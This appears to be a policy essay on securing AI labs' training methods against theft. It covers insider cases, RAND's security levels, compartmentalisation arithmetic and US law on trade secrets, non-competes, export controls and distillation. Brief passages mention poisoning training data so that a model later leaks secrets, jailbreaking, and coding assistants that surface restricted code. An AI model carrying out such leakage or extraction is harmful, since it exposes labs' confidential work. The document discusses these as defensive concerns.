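In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and, Toner told the Senate, extracted proprietary information about how the company develops its technology. Toner sat on OpenAI's board that year, but she cites the July 2024 New York Times article that made the breach public. OpenAI had told its staff about it in April 2023. The Times reported that the intruder read discussions in an employee forum but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. No public evidence connects the stolen information to a competitor's model.

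Internal messages are a good source of algorithmic insights and of news about which experiments failed. They are also very easy to smuggle out because text takes up so little space. Twenty thousand messages of 500 characters each take up about ten megabytes, and a three-terabyte file of model weights is 300,000 times as large. A security team that watches for big transfers might therefore miss the theft of these messages, even if it might catch someone stealing the weights.

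But colleagues leave a lot unsaid in their messages to each other. They refer to projects by code name and assume the reader knows what the team tried the week before. A private individual would probably have struggled to use the messages, while an experienced researcher at a rival lab could have learned a good deal from them.

Another confirmed intrusion was the March 2026 breach of Mercor, the training data supplier, though it remains unclear how much the stolen files reveal about the labs' training. Other victims may well have kept intrusions quiet. OpenAI's staff knew about the 2023 breach for more than a year before the public did.

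### What the recorded cases can show

Ding is the best-documented thief of AI know-how partly because he was so careless. The judge said the trial evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding advertised his connection with Google's technology in a presentation in Beijing, and Google discovered the main theft only because someone reported it. If he had taken the same documents and quietly accepted a job in China, Google might never have looked.

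A record of people who were caught will therefore contain too many careless thieves like Ding. Suppose careless thieves commit 20 thefts in total and skilled thieves commit another 20, and that half of the careless thefts become public but only 2% of the skilled ones do. The public will hear of about ten careless thefts and probably no skilled ones, and may conclude that thieves are amateurs. An intelligence service would belong to the skilled group. It could use an insider who stays in the job and sends out a little at a time, and the lab that received the material would have good reason to present the results as its own work.

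Some thefts that companies detect never reach a court, because the company may prefer to keep them quiet and prosecutors need a suspect they can arrest. The FBI searched Ding's home one day before he was due to fly to Beijing. If he had got there, he might still have been indicted, but he probably would not have been tried, and the public would know much less about what he took and how.

Prosecutors also choose which cases to pursue. Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if the case had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The Justice Department had ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese espionage, in 2022 after a series of mostly failed cases against academics, but senior officials still publicised Ding's indictment heavily. If Chhabria's suspicion is right, the record will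 overstate China's share of the thefts, because similar thefts for companies elsewhere are less likely to be prosecuted.

The record can also make theft look more serious than it was. Accusations usually get more attention when they are made than when they fail, and the most dramatic parts of both the Ding and xAI cases failed in court. Companies that sue may also have other reasons to attack a rival. Musk, for example, was suing OpenAI and Microsoft for up to $134 billion in a separate dispute.

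The Ding case is good evidence of how well Google's defences worked against an insider in 2022 and 2023, but not of how many insiders stole documents or whether other labs were harder to steal from. Ding, a mid-level engineer with no known training as a spy, removed documents for almost a year, even though Google logged trillions of events on its computers every day. A trained agent with the same access could presumably have done at least as well.

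The lack of proven state theft tells us little unless we know how likely a theft would be to become public. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen a particular lab's methods, and that such a theft would have a 10% chance of becoming public. If nothing becomes public, the analyst should lower the estimate only to 47%. If the theft would have an 80% chance of becoming public, the analyst should lower the estimate to 17%. Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of exposure, and it is probably low when the thief is a competent intelligence service. Even if it were zero, the estimate would stay at 50%, so a lack of public evidence is never a reason to think theft more likely.

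## What labs can keep secret, and what it costs them

A lab can keep a trained model on a few servers and control every copy. The lab's methods are harder to guard because researchers use them all day and leave traces in code, chats and colleagues' memories. Under RAND's earlier guidance on weights, labs at the second of five security levels or higher should keep weights on servers and never on laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it may be impossible to isolate insights in the same way.

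Surveillance is also a bigger threat to ideas than to model weights, because an idea can be so compact. One photo of a screen may show a whole method, and a hidden microphone can be enough to capture one too. For someone stealing weights, a microphone is at best a first step, perhaps towards getting a password.

AI assistants have added another way for secrets to leak. A coding assistant that can read a lab's entire codebase may suggest lines from a project that the programmer has no permission to see. Narrowing the assistant's access makes it less useful, and that loss matters more as AI does more of the research.

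### What 20 experts thought

The RAND team based its study partly on a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended, another ten contributed in writing, and the team interviewed eight experts in depth. The study lists 44 routes of attack in nine categories: malicious code, stolen credentials, flaws in access controls, ways around those controls, attacks on AI systems, human sources, access to networks and surveillance, physical entry, and suppliers.

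Of the 44 routes, 38 came from RAND's earlier work on model weights and six were new. Three of the new ones involve watching or listening. Two involve people revealing information, either former employees or current staff whom a stranger draws out in conversation. The last is tampering with training data so that a model later leaks information.

The experts judged which routes were feasible for attackers of five strengths, and the RAND team reported the results on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts' top concern was human sources, including employees who give something away by accident. They also thought even an amateur could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or former employees, because these attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

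The ratings are less precise than they look. Each expert answered only yes or no, and the team combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score means that many experts thought an attack was possible, not that they thought it was easy. Even if the experts were a random sample of security experts, 14 yes answers out of 20 would give a 95% interval of 48% to 85% for the share who would say yes.

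The participants weren't a random sample. Only one had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, while three specialised in gathering intelligence from human sources, which may have helped put human sources at the top of the ranking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers a different subject, so outsiders can't see how close the ranking was. Still, the top ranking for human sources fits the case of Linwei Ding, who took Google's documents without hacking.

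### Five levels of protection

The team then described five insight security levels. Each level is meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one below it and requires all the lower levels' measures.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Typical measures | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Intrusion alarms; private copies of models for internal tests | Hardly any |
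| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sensitive research only for teams that need it; exit procedures; staff training | Small |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Codenamed projects with controlled access; no personal devices; monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's help | Separate encryption keys for each project; travel approval; remote work only from approved sites | A different way of working |
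| 5 | A thousand specialists with several years, up to $1 billion and a state's full support | Government-style clearance; no remote work; staff confined to one project | Security comes before convenience, even in an emergency |

Research begins to suffer at level 3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare that level to what security-conscious defence contractors already do, so a company can evidently operate under it. At level 4, staff with access to the most sensitive insights have to report relationships someone could use to pressure them, and the lab reviews their papers and social media posts. At level 5, they may have to live on site.

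Even then, the RAND team writes only that a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the attacks it is designed for, whereas it says systems at the first four levels would "likely" do so.

The top two levels can also take years to reach, because a lab may need special buildings, a way to vet staff and help from the government. A lab that waits to start this work until it has discovered something dangerous will probably be too late to protect the discovery from a major state.

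The experts agreed fairly well about the first two levels but much less about the strictest measures. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered shielded and soundproofed rooms essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted the rooms were worth the money. Hardly anyone disputed that strong security would be expensive, but the experts disagreed about when a lab's secrets were valuable enough to justify it.

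### Splitting up a recipe

The RAND team's main recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information their job requires. Its example is an imaginary lab whose training team has found a recipe that needs much less computing power than competitors' methods. Dr. Chen, on the data team, wants to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of data.

At a lab without compartments, one of Chen's colleagues pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At level 2, the head of the training team sends her a summary that answers her question. At level 3, someone prepares a summary that leaves out the recipe's techniques and settings and sends it through a monitored channel. The transfer raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material. At level 4, two people have to approve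 the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe, and staff carry the summary between buildings by hand.

Chen always gets an answer, but the answers come more slowly and cover less. If the summary leaves out something that neither team realised was important, she can't look through the recipe herself to find it. Collins's laser builders often had this problem even when they wanted to help one another.

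Suppose that 300 people know a full recipe and each has a 0.1% chance of passing it on in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that it escapes within the year is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

If 20 people know a secret and each independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that it leaks that year is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. Over five years the chance rises to about 9.5%, and it keeps growing, so even a small group can't count on keeping a secret indefinitely.

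The formula makes a strong assumption that people leak independently of one another. Colleagues go to the same parties and sometimes change jobs together, so leaks may cluster, making a year without any leak more likely than the formula suggests. The 20 people who remain may also be riskier than the average member of the original 300, since they are probably senior, and spies and recruiters can concentrate on them. If each has a 0.5% chance of passing the recipe on each year, the yearly risk of a leak is 9.5% instead of 2%.

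Instead of telling fewer people, the lab could divide the recipe among all 300. If it makes 15 parts and gives each to a different group of 20, the chance that at least one part leaks is still 26%, because everyone still knows something. However, a single leak now gives a follower only a fifteenth of the recipe. This helps a lot if the parts are useful only together, but much less if one sentence in one part contains most of the value.

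### What labs do now

OpenAI calls compartmentalisation "information tenting". While it was developing its reasoning model o1, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. "You either had everything or nothing," one person familiar with the policy told the Financial Times. Rumours about the model, codenamed Strawberry, still reached the press. OpenAI has since refined the system.

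OpenAI further tightened its information controls and staff vetting in 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) links the speed of these changes to the suspicion that DeepSeek had trained R1 on ChatGPT's outputs. If so, the response didn't match the threat very well, because a company can distil a model through its API without inside access to the lab.

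By November 2026 OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off some parts of its offices with turnstiles, according to the Financial Times, as cited in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

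Anthropic's stock market filing explains some of this caution. The company told investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to try. It also warned that governments or competitors might pressure employees after they join, which a background check at hiring can't rule out.

These measures resemble parts of RAND's level 3 and occasionally level 4, but a few strict rules don't put a lab at either level. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on RAND's scale for securing model weights. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied their practices, said they were "not even fully" at level 3. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier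 labs were between levels 2 and 3.

Nobody has published a similar assessment for insights. But each security level for insights includes the measures of the matching level for weights, so if Rosen is right, neither company can be fully at level 3 for insights either. Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was not good enough against sophisticated insiders or government hackers using advanced techniques. By RAND's standards, both labs can hope to stop an ordinary criminal, but a determined state could probably get their methods.

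*OpenAI, Anthropic accelerate encryption overhaul to 2027* (Betz, 2026) reports that unreleased models recently found mathematical flaws in the encryption that protects the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to their cryptographic research and issued a joint statement about their own defences. They now plan to adopt post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers, by early 2027, several years earlier than planned. RAND includes this type of encryption among its level 4 measures.

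*Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes the labs' statement that "American labs are not the only research labs," and the labs didn't suggest that they could keep such discoveries to themselves. Two companies had already reached similar capabilities, so neither could have contained them by keeping quiet on its own. But even a short delay is useful, because it gives banks, governments and the labs time to replace the vulnerable encryption.

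### Slower research and harder recruiting

No lab seems to have published a figure for how much secrecy slows its research, but the slowdown that would cancel the benefit can be estimated. Suppose a lab's methods are a year ahead of a follower's and a leak would wipe out that lead. If 300 people know the methods, the chance of a leak is 26% a year, and the expected loss is 3.1 months a year. If 20 people know them, the expected loss is about a week. Restricting the methods to 20 people therefore saves about 2.9 months of the lab's lead each year, and a slowdown of that size would cancel the benefit.

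If the restrictions slow the lab's own research by a fifth, the lab loses 2.4 months a year, and secrecy is only just worthwhile. If they slow research by a quarter, the lab loses more time than it saves. In practice, the balance depends on how much a leak would help the follower, which is usually less than this example assumes.

A lab that cares more about danger than about its lead would weigh the drawbacks of secrecy differently. Slower progress at the lab does not in itself reduce safety, and may even improve it, but it becomes a problem if a less careful competitor overtakes it.

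Compartments also make some research harder, because someone deciding how to train the next model may need to combine what the data, architecture and infrastructure teams have learned. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say this is a particular difficulty at level 5, where staff on the most sensitive projects can't belong to two compartments at once. A lab can reduce the harm by letting a few senior people see everything, but those people then become the best targets for spies.

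Strict rules presumably make recruiting harder too. A researcher with several well-paid options may not want to give up working from home or ask permission to travel. DeepMind's experience suggests that even publication review may put some people off. Competitors with looser rules can then hire these researchers.

Foreign-born researchers may bear more of this burden than their colleagues. On 13 October 2026 the FBI arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI for allegedly planting a recording device in its headquarters. The engineer was a permanent resident who had lived in the United States for more than a decade. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fierce debate afterwards about the industry's international workforce. Yet the government had not charged the engineer with foreign espionage or said whether another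 country was involved, according to Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).

RAND's level 5 would limit the most sensitive insights to people cleared by a single country, such as the United States. This would exclude some people whom a foreign government could easily threaten through their families, but also many loyal researchers. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" in April and wanted a faster route to citizenship for them. Researchers whom American labs turn away can still work for a competitor abroad.

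Citizenship is also a poor guide to who will betray a secret. RAND's examples of people who cooperated with a foreign power include Robert Hanssen, an American FBI agent who spied for money. Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that labs can protect national security and still recruit the world's best researchers if they base their vetting on risk. For example, a lab could more closely vet anyone about to join a sensitive project, wherever they were born. It would still have to make sure that it did not use nationality as a proxy for risk.

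### Who is left to notice a danger

When a lab lets fewer people know how a model works, fewer people might notice that something is wrong with it. Suppose each person who sees the details of a training run has a 1% chance of spotting a hidden danger. By the same formula as before, the chance that at least one person spots it is 95% with 300 people and 18% with 20.

The lab can recover much of this by choosing whom to admit. If it adds five safety specialists who each have a 20% chance of spotting the danger, the group's chance rises from 18% to 73%. If the five are as discreet as the existing members, the yearly risk of a leak rises only from 2.0% to 2.5%. These numbers are invented, and the real gain could be smaller because people who work together may all miss the same thing. Still, a lab probably should not exclude safety staff from a secret project just because the project could run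 without them.

Employees do notice dangers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought AI's power was growing dangerously faster than people's ability to control it. Staff outside a project's compartment would find it harder to judge the dangers of its model. But employees who describe an unreleased model to a journalist are also leaking information, and a lab that wants to stop leaks may treat a warning the same way as the disclosure of a trade secret.

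Outside evaluators could make up for some of what employees can't see, but secrecy limits them too. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they worry the findings could reveal trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). A lab may reasonably want to remove a training method from an evaluator's report, but the same control would let it remove an embarrassing test result, and readers couldn't tell which it had removed.

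Bengio and Stix (2025), in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, regard private AI development inside companies as a serious threat to society. Their concern applies even to a lab with perfect security. If a company uses a powerful model only internally and few of its staff understand it, nobody outside can judge whether the company still controls it.

A lab can reduce these burdens by guarding less. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a lab could separate methods that improve AI in general from methods specific to dangerous capabilities, such as making models better at designing pathogens. It could then keep the second group very secret while most of its researchers worked normally. A follower could still reach the same dangerous capabilities through general improvements.

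Employees also need a safe way to report what they see. RAND's level 2 includes protection for whistleblowers, partly because staff who report a colleague's suspicious behaviour help to catch spies. But by level 4 the lab also monitors the content of employees' messages, so someone who wants to report the lab itself would have good reason to worry that it was reading theirs.

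## What the law can restrict

A lab's security rules bind only the people who work for it. When a researcher has left, or a company abroad has collected a million answers from the lab's model, the lab needs a court or a government to intervene. American law matters most because most frontier labs are American. It provides for measures as narrow as a lawsuit over a single document and as broad as export controls on a whole class of technology.

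### Trade secret suits and prosecutions

A training method is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and the lab takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made stealing trade secrets a federal crime, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let their owners sue in federal court. Lawyers cited in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say AI companies are turning to such suits partly because they have few other intellectual property rights in their technology.

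| Case | Who brings it | What they have to prove | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil suit | The owner | Someone acquired, disclosed or used the secret, and knew or should have known that improper means were involved | A court order and damages, up to tripled in total if the taking was wilful and malicious |
| Theft of trade secrets | Federal prosecutors | The defendant knowingly took the secret, meant somebody other than the owner to profit, and meant or knew that this would hurt the owner | Up to ten years in prison |
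| Economic espionage | Federal prosecutors | The defendant knowingly took the secret, and meant or knew that this would benefit a foreign government or its agents | Up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine |

Prosecutors can prove economic espionage without showing that anyone profited or that the owner lost anything, but they need evidence that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign state. Linwei Ding's espionage convictions failed for lack of such evidence, while his theft convictions stood.

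The 2016 act also limits what a lab can ask a court to do when a researcher leaves. A judge may not forbid someone to take a job, and may attach conditions to the job only on evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, not merely because of what the person knows. Suppose a researcher leaves OpenAI for Google and remembers three unpublished methods. OpenAI can ask a court to keep the researcher off a project if messages show that the researcher has promised one of the methods to the team working on it, but it has no case under the act if it can show only that the researcher knows the methods. Even with good evidence, OpenAI has to separate each secret from the general skill that courts let every worker keep.

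American courts can sometimes punish conduct abroad if part of it happened in the United States or the offender is American. Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, had used Motorola's stolen code in its radios. In 2024 a federal appeals court let Motorola recover money for Hytera's foreign sales because Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows. A Chinese lab with no American business or property would have less to fear from a judgment.

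These cases are also slow. The jury convicted Ding three years and eight months after he began copying Google's files. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, they improve more than 50-fold in that time. Damages can compensate a lab for a stolen method, and the prospect of prison may deter some thieves, but a verdict that late won't keep the method from a follower.

### Non-compete clauses

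To enforce a non-compete clause, a lab has to prove only that a former employee joined a competitor too soon, not that anyone took anything. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, has treated such clauses as void since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024, it has also treated clauses signed in other states as void.

In April 2024 the FTC issued a similar nationwide ban on noncompete clauses, which it estimated covered about 30 million American workers. A federal judge in Texas struck the rule down that August, before it took effect. The commission dropped its appeal in September 2025, so state law still determines whether these clauses are enforceable.

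Labs can't easily get the same result by agreeing not to hire one another's staff. The Justice Department sued Apple, Google, Intel and other companies over such agreements in 2010 and made them stop, and four of the companies later paid their workers $415 million. A similar agreement among frontier labs would risk similar legal action, even if the labs made it for safety reasons.

British courts do enforce non-competes if they go no further than the employer's legitimate interests require. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using them for some of its British staff, in some cases for up to a year, while continuing to pay them. By the time such a researcher joins a rival, the leading methods may be three times as efficient as the ones the researcher remembers. Judgement about experiments goes out of date more slowly, so a rival may still be willing to wait. Chinese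 law allows non-competes of up to two years if the employer pays compensation, so a lab in Beijing that is behind can do more to stop its researchers from joining rivals than a leading lab in San Francisco can.

California's rule may be one reason the leading labs are in California. Silicon Valley and the Route 128 area around Boston were comparable centres of electronics in the 1970s, but Silicon Valley then grew much faster. The planning scholar AnnaLee Saxenian attributed this to a culture in which engineers moved freely between companies and shared what they knew. In 1999 the law professor Ronald Gilson argued that this culture depended on the law, because California, unlike Massachusetts, didn't enforce non-competes.

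Gilson argues that each company wants to keep its own engineers and hire its neighbours'. If courts enforce non-competes, every company uses them, so know-how stops circulating and the whole region becomes less inventive. No company will give up its clauses alone, because it would lose staff and gain nobody. California's rule made all of them give up the clauses at once. Legislators hadn't planned this, since the rule came from a nineteenth-century legal code. Gilson thought trade secret law was too costly and uncertain for companies to use it in place of non-competes to keep their engineers.

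Later studies support the first half of the argument, that the law affects how often people move. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer found in 2006 that computer workers changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in centres of the computer industry outside California. The rate was also high elsewhere in California, which suggests that state law mattered more than anything specific to the valley. Michigan legalised non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, which created a natural experiment. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming found that inventors' moves between employers then fell by 8% relative to states that didn't enforce the clauses. Neither result shows that mobility made Silicon Valley rich, because the area also had Stanford University, defence contracts and investors.

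If Gilson was right, the free movement of employees between companies helped build the industry that now leads, and a policy of secrecy would do harm that no single lab would notice. Free movement also let Anthropic's founders compete with OpenAI as soon as they left. Enforcing non-competes would slow the spread of dangerous know-how, but also of everything else engineers learn, including how to make models safer.

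Employment law can also interfere with a lab's own precautions. Toner told the Senate that state law may discourage AI companies from intensively vetting and monitoring staff, which any serious defence against insiders requires. She asked Congress to consider removing that barrier, but wanted companies to apply such checks to particular people with access to sensitive secrets rather than to foreigners in general.

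### Export controls on know-how

Export controls can stop a transfer before it happens. The US Commerce Department keeps a list of goods, software and technology that exporters need a licence to send to certain countries. "Technology" includes unpublished know-how for developing or producing something on the list. Explaining it to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. An engineer in California may need a licence to describe a controlled chipmaking process to a Chinese colleague, unless the colleague has a green card.

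This rule seldom affects what a frontier lab can say about training, because the list covers some chip technology but generally not methods for training language models. The controls also don't apply to published information or to fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily share and have not agreed to restrict. A lab's private training methods fit neither exemption, but the lab can free them from the controls by publishing them.

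Officials can also restrict particular recipients by putting them on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. An American company then generally needs a licence to send them even ordinary technology, which would include an unpublished training recipe. Listed recipients can still read published papers.

The United States has tried to control models themselves only once. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to the export control list. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Even if the rule had survived, controlling the weights would not have stopped a lab's employee from explaining the training method abroad.

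China went further on 16 October 2026, when its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not foreign customers who use the models through a website, an app or an API. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and provides for simpler licensing of open-source exports. ChinaTalk reported that exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

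Because of the exemption, DeepSeek's published recipe for R1 remains free for anyone to use. The draft could still affect methods that Chinese labs have not yet described, depending on how officials treat papers awaiting publication. If officials discouraged such papers, developers everywhere, including the American labs, would lose one of the most detailed sources of training know-how.

### Secrecy orders and the right to publish

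Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can order a private inventor to keep an invention secret. Defence agencies may review patent applications. If they judge that publication would harm national security, the patent office withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. The order lasts a year, but officials can renew it indefinitely. Around 6,000 such orders are in force. An inventor who ignores one risks up to two years in prison.

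A lab can avoid this by not applying for a patent, and it has good reasons not to apply anyway. Patent applicants must explain how their inventions work, and a lab would struggle to find out whether a rival was using a patented training method in private.

Officials can't simply classify the method instead, because classification normally applies only to information the government owns, produces or controls, such as work a lab does under a secret contract. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design no matter who works it out.

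The government tested that exception in 1979 against The Progressive, a small Wisconsin magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training, had pieced together the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from public documents and interviews. The government asked a federal court to stop the magazine from publishing his article. The government faced a heavy burden, because eight years earlier the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Judge Robert Warren nevertheless issued a preliminary injunction in March. He accepted that the article did not give instructions for building a bomb, but thought that a wrong decision in the magazine's favour could contribute to a nuclear war.

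The order kept the article out of print for about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and The Progressive published the article in November. No higher court had ruled on the injunction, so nobody knows whether one would have upheld it.

The government would have a harder time stopping a paper on AI training. No statute treats training methods as the Atomic Energy Act treats bomb designs. Congress could pass one, but officials would still have to persuade a court that publication would cause grave harm, directly and soon. That would be harder to show for a method that makes models reason better than for a hydrogen bomb design, because the method has thousands of uses, nearly all of them harmless. Hansen's letter also illustrates the possibility,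 which no statute can prevent, that somebody else will work out the same idea and publish it first.

The government can't easily use export rules to get around the Constitution either. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish encryption code online. An appeals panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rule before the rehearing took place. The courts have never settled how far export controls can restrict the publication of code.

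All these limits apply to the government. A lab can still require its own researchers to keep quiet if they agreed to it in their contracts.

### Whether the law covers distillation

When a customer breaks a lab's ban on distillation, the lab has four possible claims under existing American law:

| Claim | The lab's argument | The main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The terms of service forbid this use | The account may belong to a reseller or a false name abroad, and federal copyright law may override the claim |
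| Copyright | The follower copied the answers | Copyright protects expression, not methods, and text that a model writes is largely not copyrightable |
| Trade secrets | The lab released the model's abilities only through controlled access | The lab sold the answers, and reverse engineering is lawful |
| Computer fraud | The follower used false identities to get past the lab's controls | Breaking terms of service is generally not a crime in itself |

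Contract is the simplest of the four, and Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* calls it the real battleground. But a state court can't use contract law to create what amounts to a copyright where federal law grants none, and a judge might decide that a ban on learning from uncopyrightable text does that.

On trade secrets, lawyers disagree about what the follower takes. Beck Reed Riden describes a theory in which the secret is everything the model has learned, which the lab spent billions of dollars to produce and chose not to distribute. In the closest precedent, a rival of a company that sold life insurance quotes used a program to collect millions of them from a public website. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that taking so many could be wrongful even though anyone could look up a single quote. But IIPLA's *Policy Experts Urge Measured Response to Chinese AI Model Distillation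 Practices* points out that the case involved a proprietary database and copied code. The quotes came straight from that database, whereas a follower that trains on Claude's answers never gets the weights that produced them.

The legal research group LawAI concludes that distillation as the labs describe it is very unlikely to support a trade secret claim. It sees more promise in a computer fraud case, because many of the alleged campaigns relied on false identities. A partner at the law firm Beck Reed Riden says it is "not clear" whether distillation is illegal (*The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*). A ruling would help, but a suit over jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) settled before the judge reached the question. An American judgment would also be hard to enforce against the defendants the labs most want to stop, because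 they are in China.

Congress is considering a bill aimed specifically at model extraction. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in April, defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction must also involve evading access controls, using false credentials, or breaking terms that specifically forbid such training. Officials could infer that purpose from the number and pattern of the requests, or from how well they matched another model's development schedule.

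In the version that Huizenga introduced, agencies would have 180 days to identify the foreign companies responsible. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the government would then publish their names, and officials would vote on whether to add each company to the Entity List. The president could also freeze their American assets. Both powers already exist, as Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) indicates, so the bill would mainly add an investigation, a deadline and public naming.

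Just Security defends leaving the asset freeze optional because a president who can choose not to impose it has something to bargain with. It concedes that past American responses to Chinese intellectual property theft give sceptics good reason to doubt that any action will follow.

Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but objects to basing sanctions on terms of service. Companies write these terms and change them often, so a lab could expose foreign researchers to sanctions by editing a web page. Maldonado would require both account fraud and systematic extraction for sanctions, and wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company it lists. The bill's penalties apply only to foreigners, so an American startup that trained on Claude's answers in violation of Anthropic's terms would face no sanctions.

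The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to none (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026), but Congress has not enacted it. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging its passage in mid-November. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. If it doesn't become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, they will have to reintroduce it.

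A newer, milder bill would have the government's standards institute write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). One of its sponsors, George Whitesides, argues that every month America's rivals are delayed is another month to build safeguards.

The executive branch hasn't used its existing powers against distillation either. By mid-October, it had put no Chinese lab on the Entity List for the practice, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Z.ai, also called Zhipu, had been on the list since January 2025 for other reasons, but Anthropic says it still collected Claude's answers in the summer of 2026.

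The listing also did not stop Zhipu from reaching a capability that an American lab had held back. In a joint report with the Select Committee on the CCP, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The listing may have slowed Zhipu, but anyone can now download its model. The committees recommend penalizing "illicit extraction", but sanctions would now affect only Zhipu's next model. Just Security also warns that other Chinese labs can learn from a distilling company's papers and open models, which sanctions on that company can't easily prevent.

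Anthropic's technical defences may have achieved more. According to Zhou, the company told customers in October that new measures had cut the amount of reasoning distillers could extract by 90 to 99%. Better coordination between labs could help too, but antitrust law makes their lawyers cautious about what the labs tell each other. Toner and Just Security both want the government to confirm that labs may share information about attacks, as it did for ordinary cybersecurity in 2014.

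### Secrecy against transparency

Other laws require labs to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. Developers may redact trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Readers of the published version can't check whether a redaction was justified.

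The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep more sensitive material, including a record of each model's design, training methods and computing power, and to give it to regulators on request. Regulators must keep the record confidential, but it contains much of what a follower would want, and each office that holds a copy adds to the risk of theft.

Toner replies to companies that cite such dangers that what the public needs to know overlaps little with what a rival wants. Toner's list of what the public needs to know includes test results, safety analyses, and how far AI has taken over a company's own research. When a rival would also want the information, a company can show it only to the government, or to an auditor on the company's premises. Officials weighing the risk of a leak should also remember that the company's own systems, which already hold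 the information, are vulnerable to spies.

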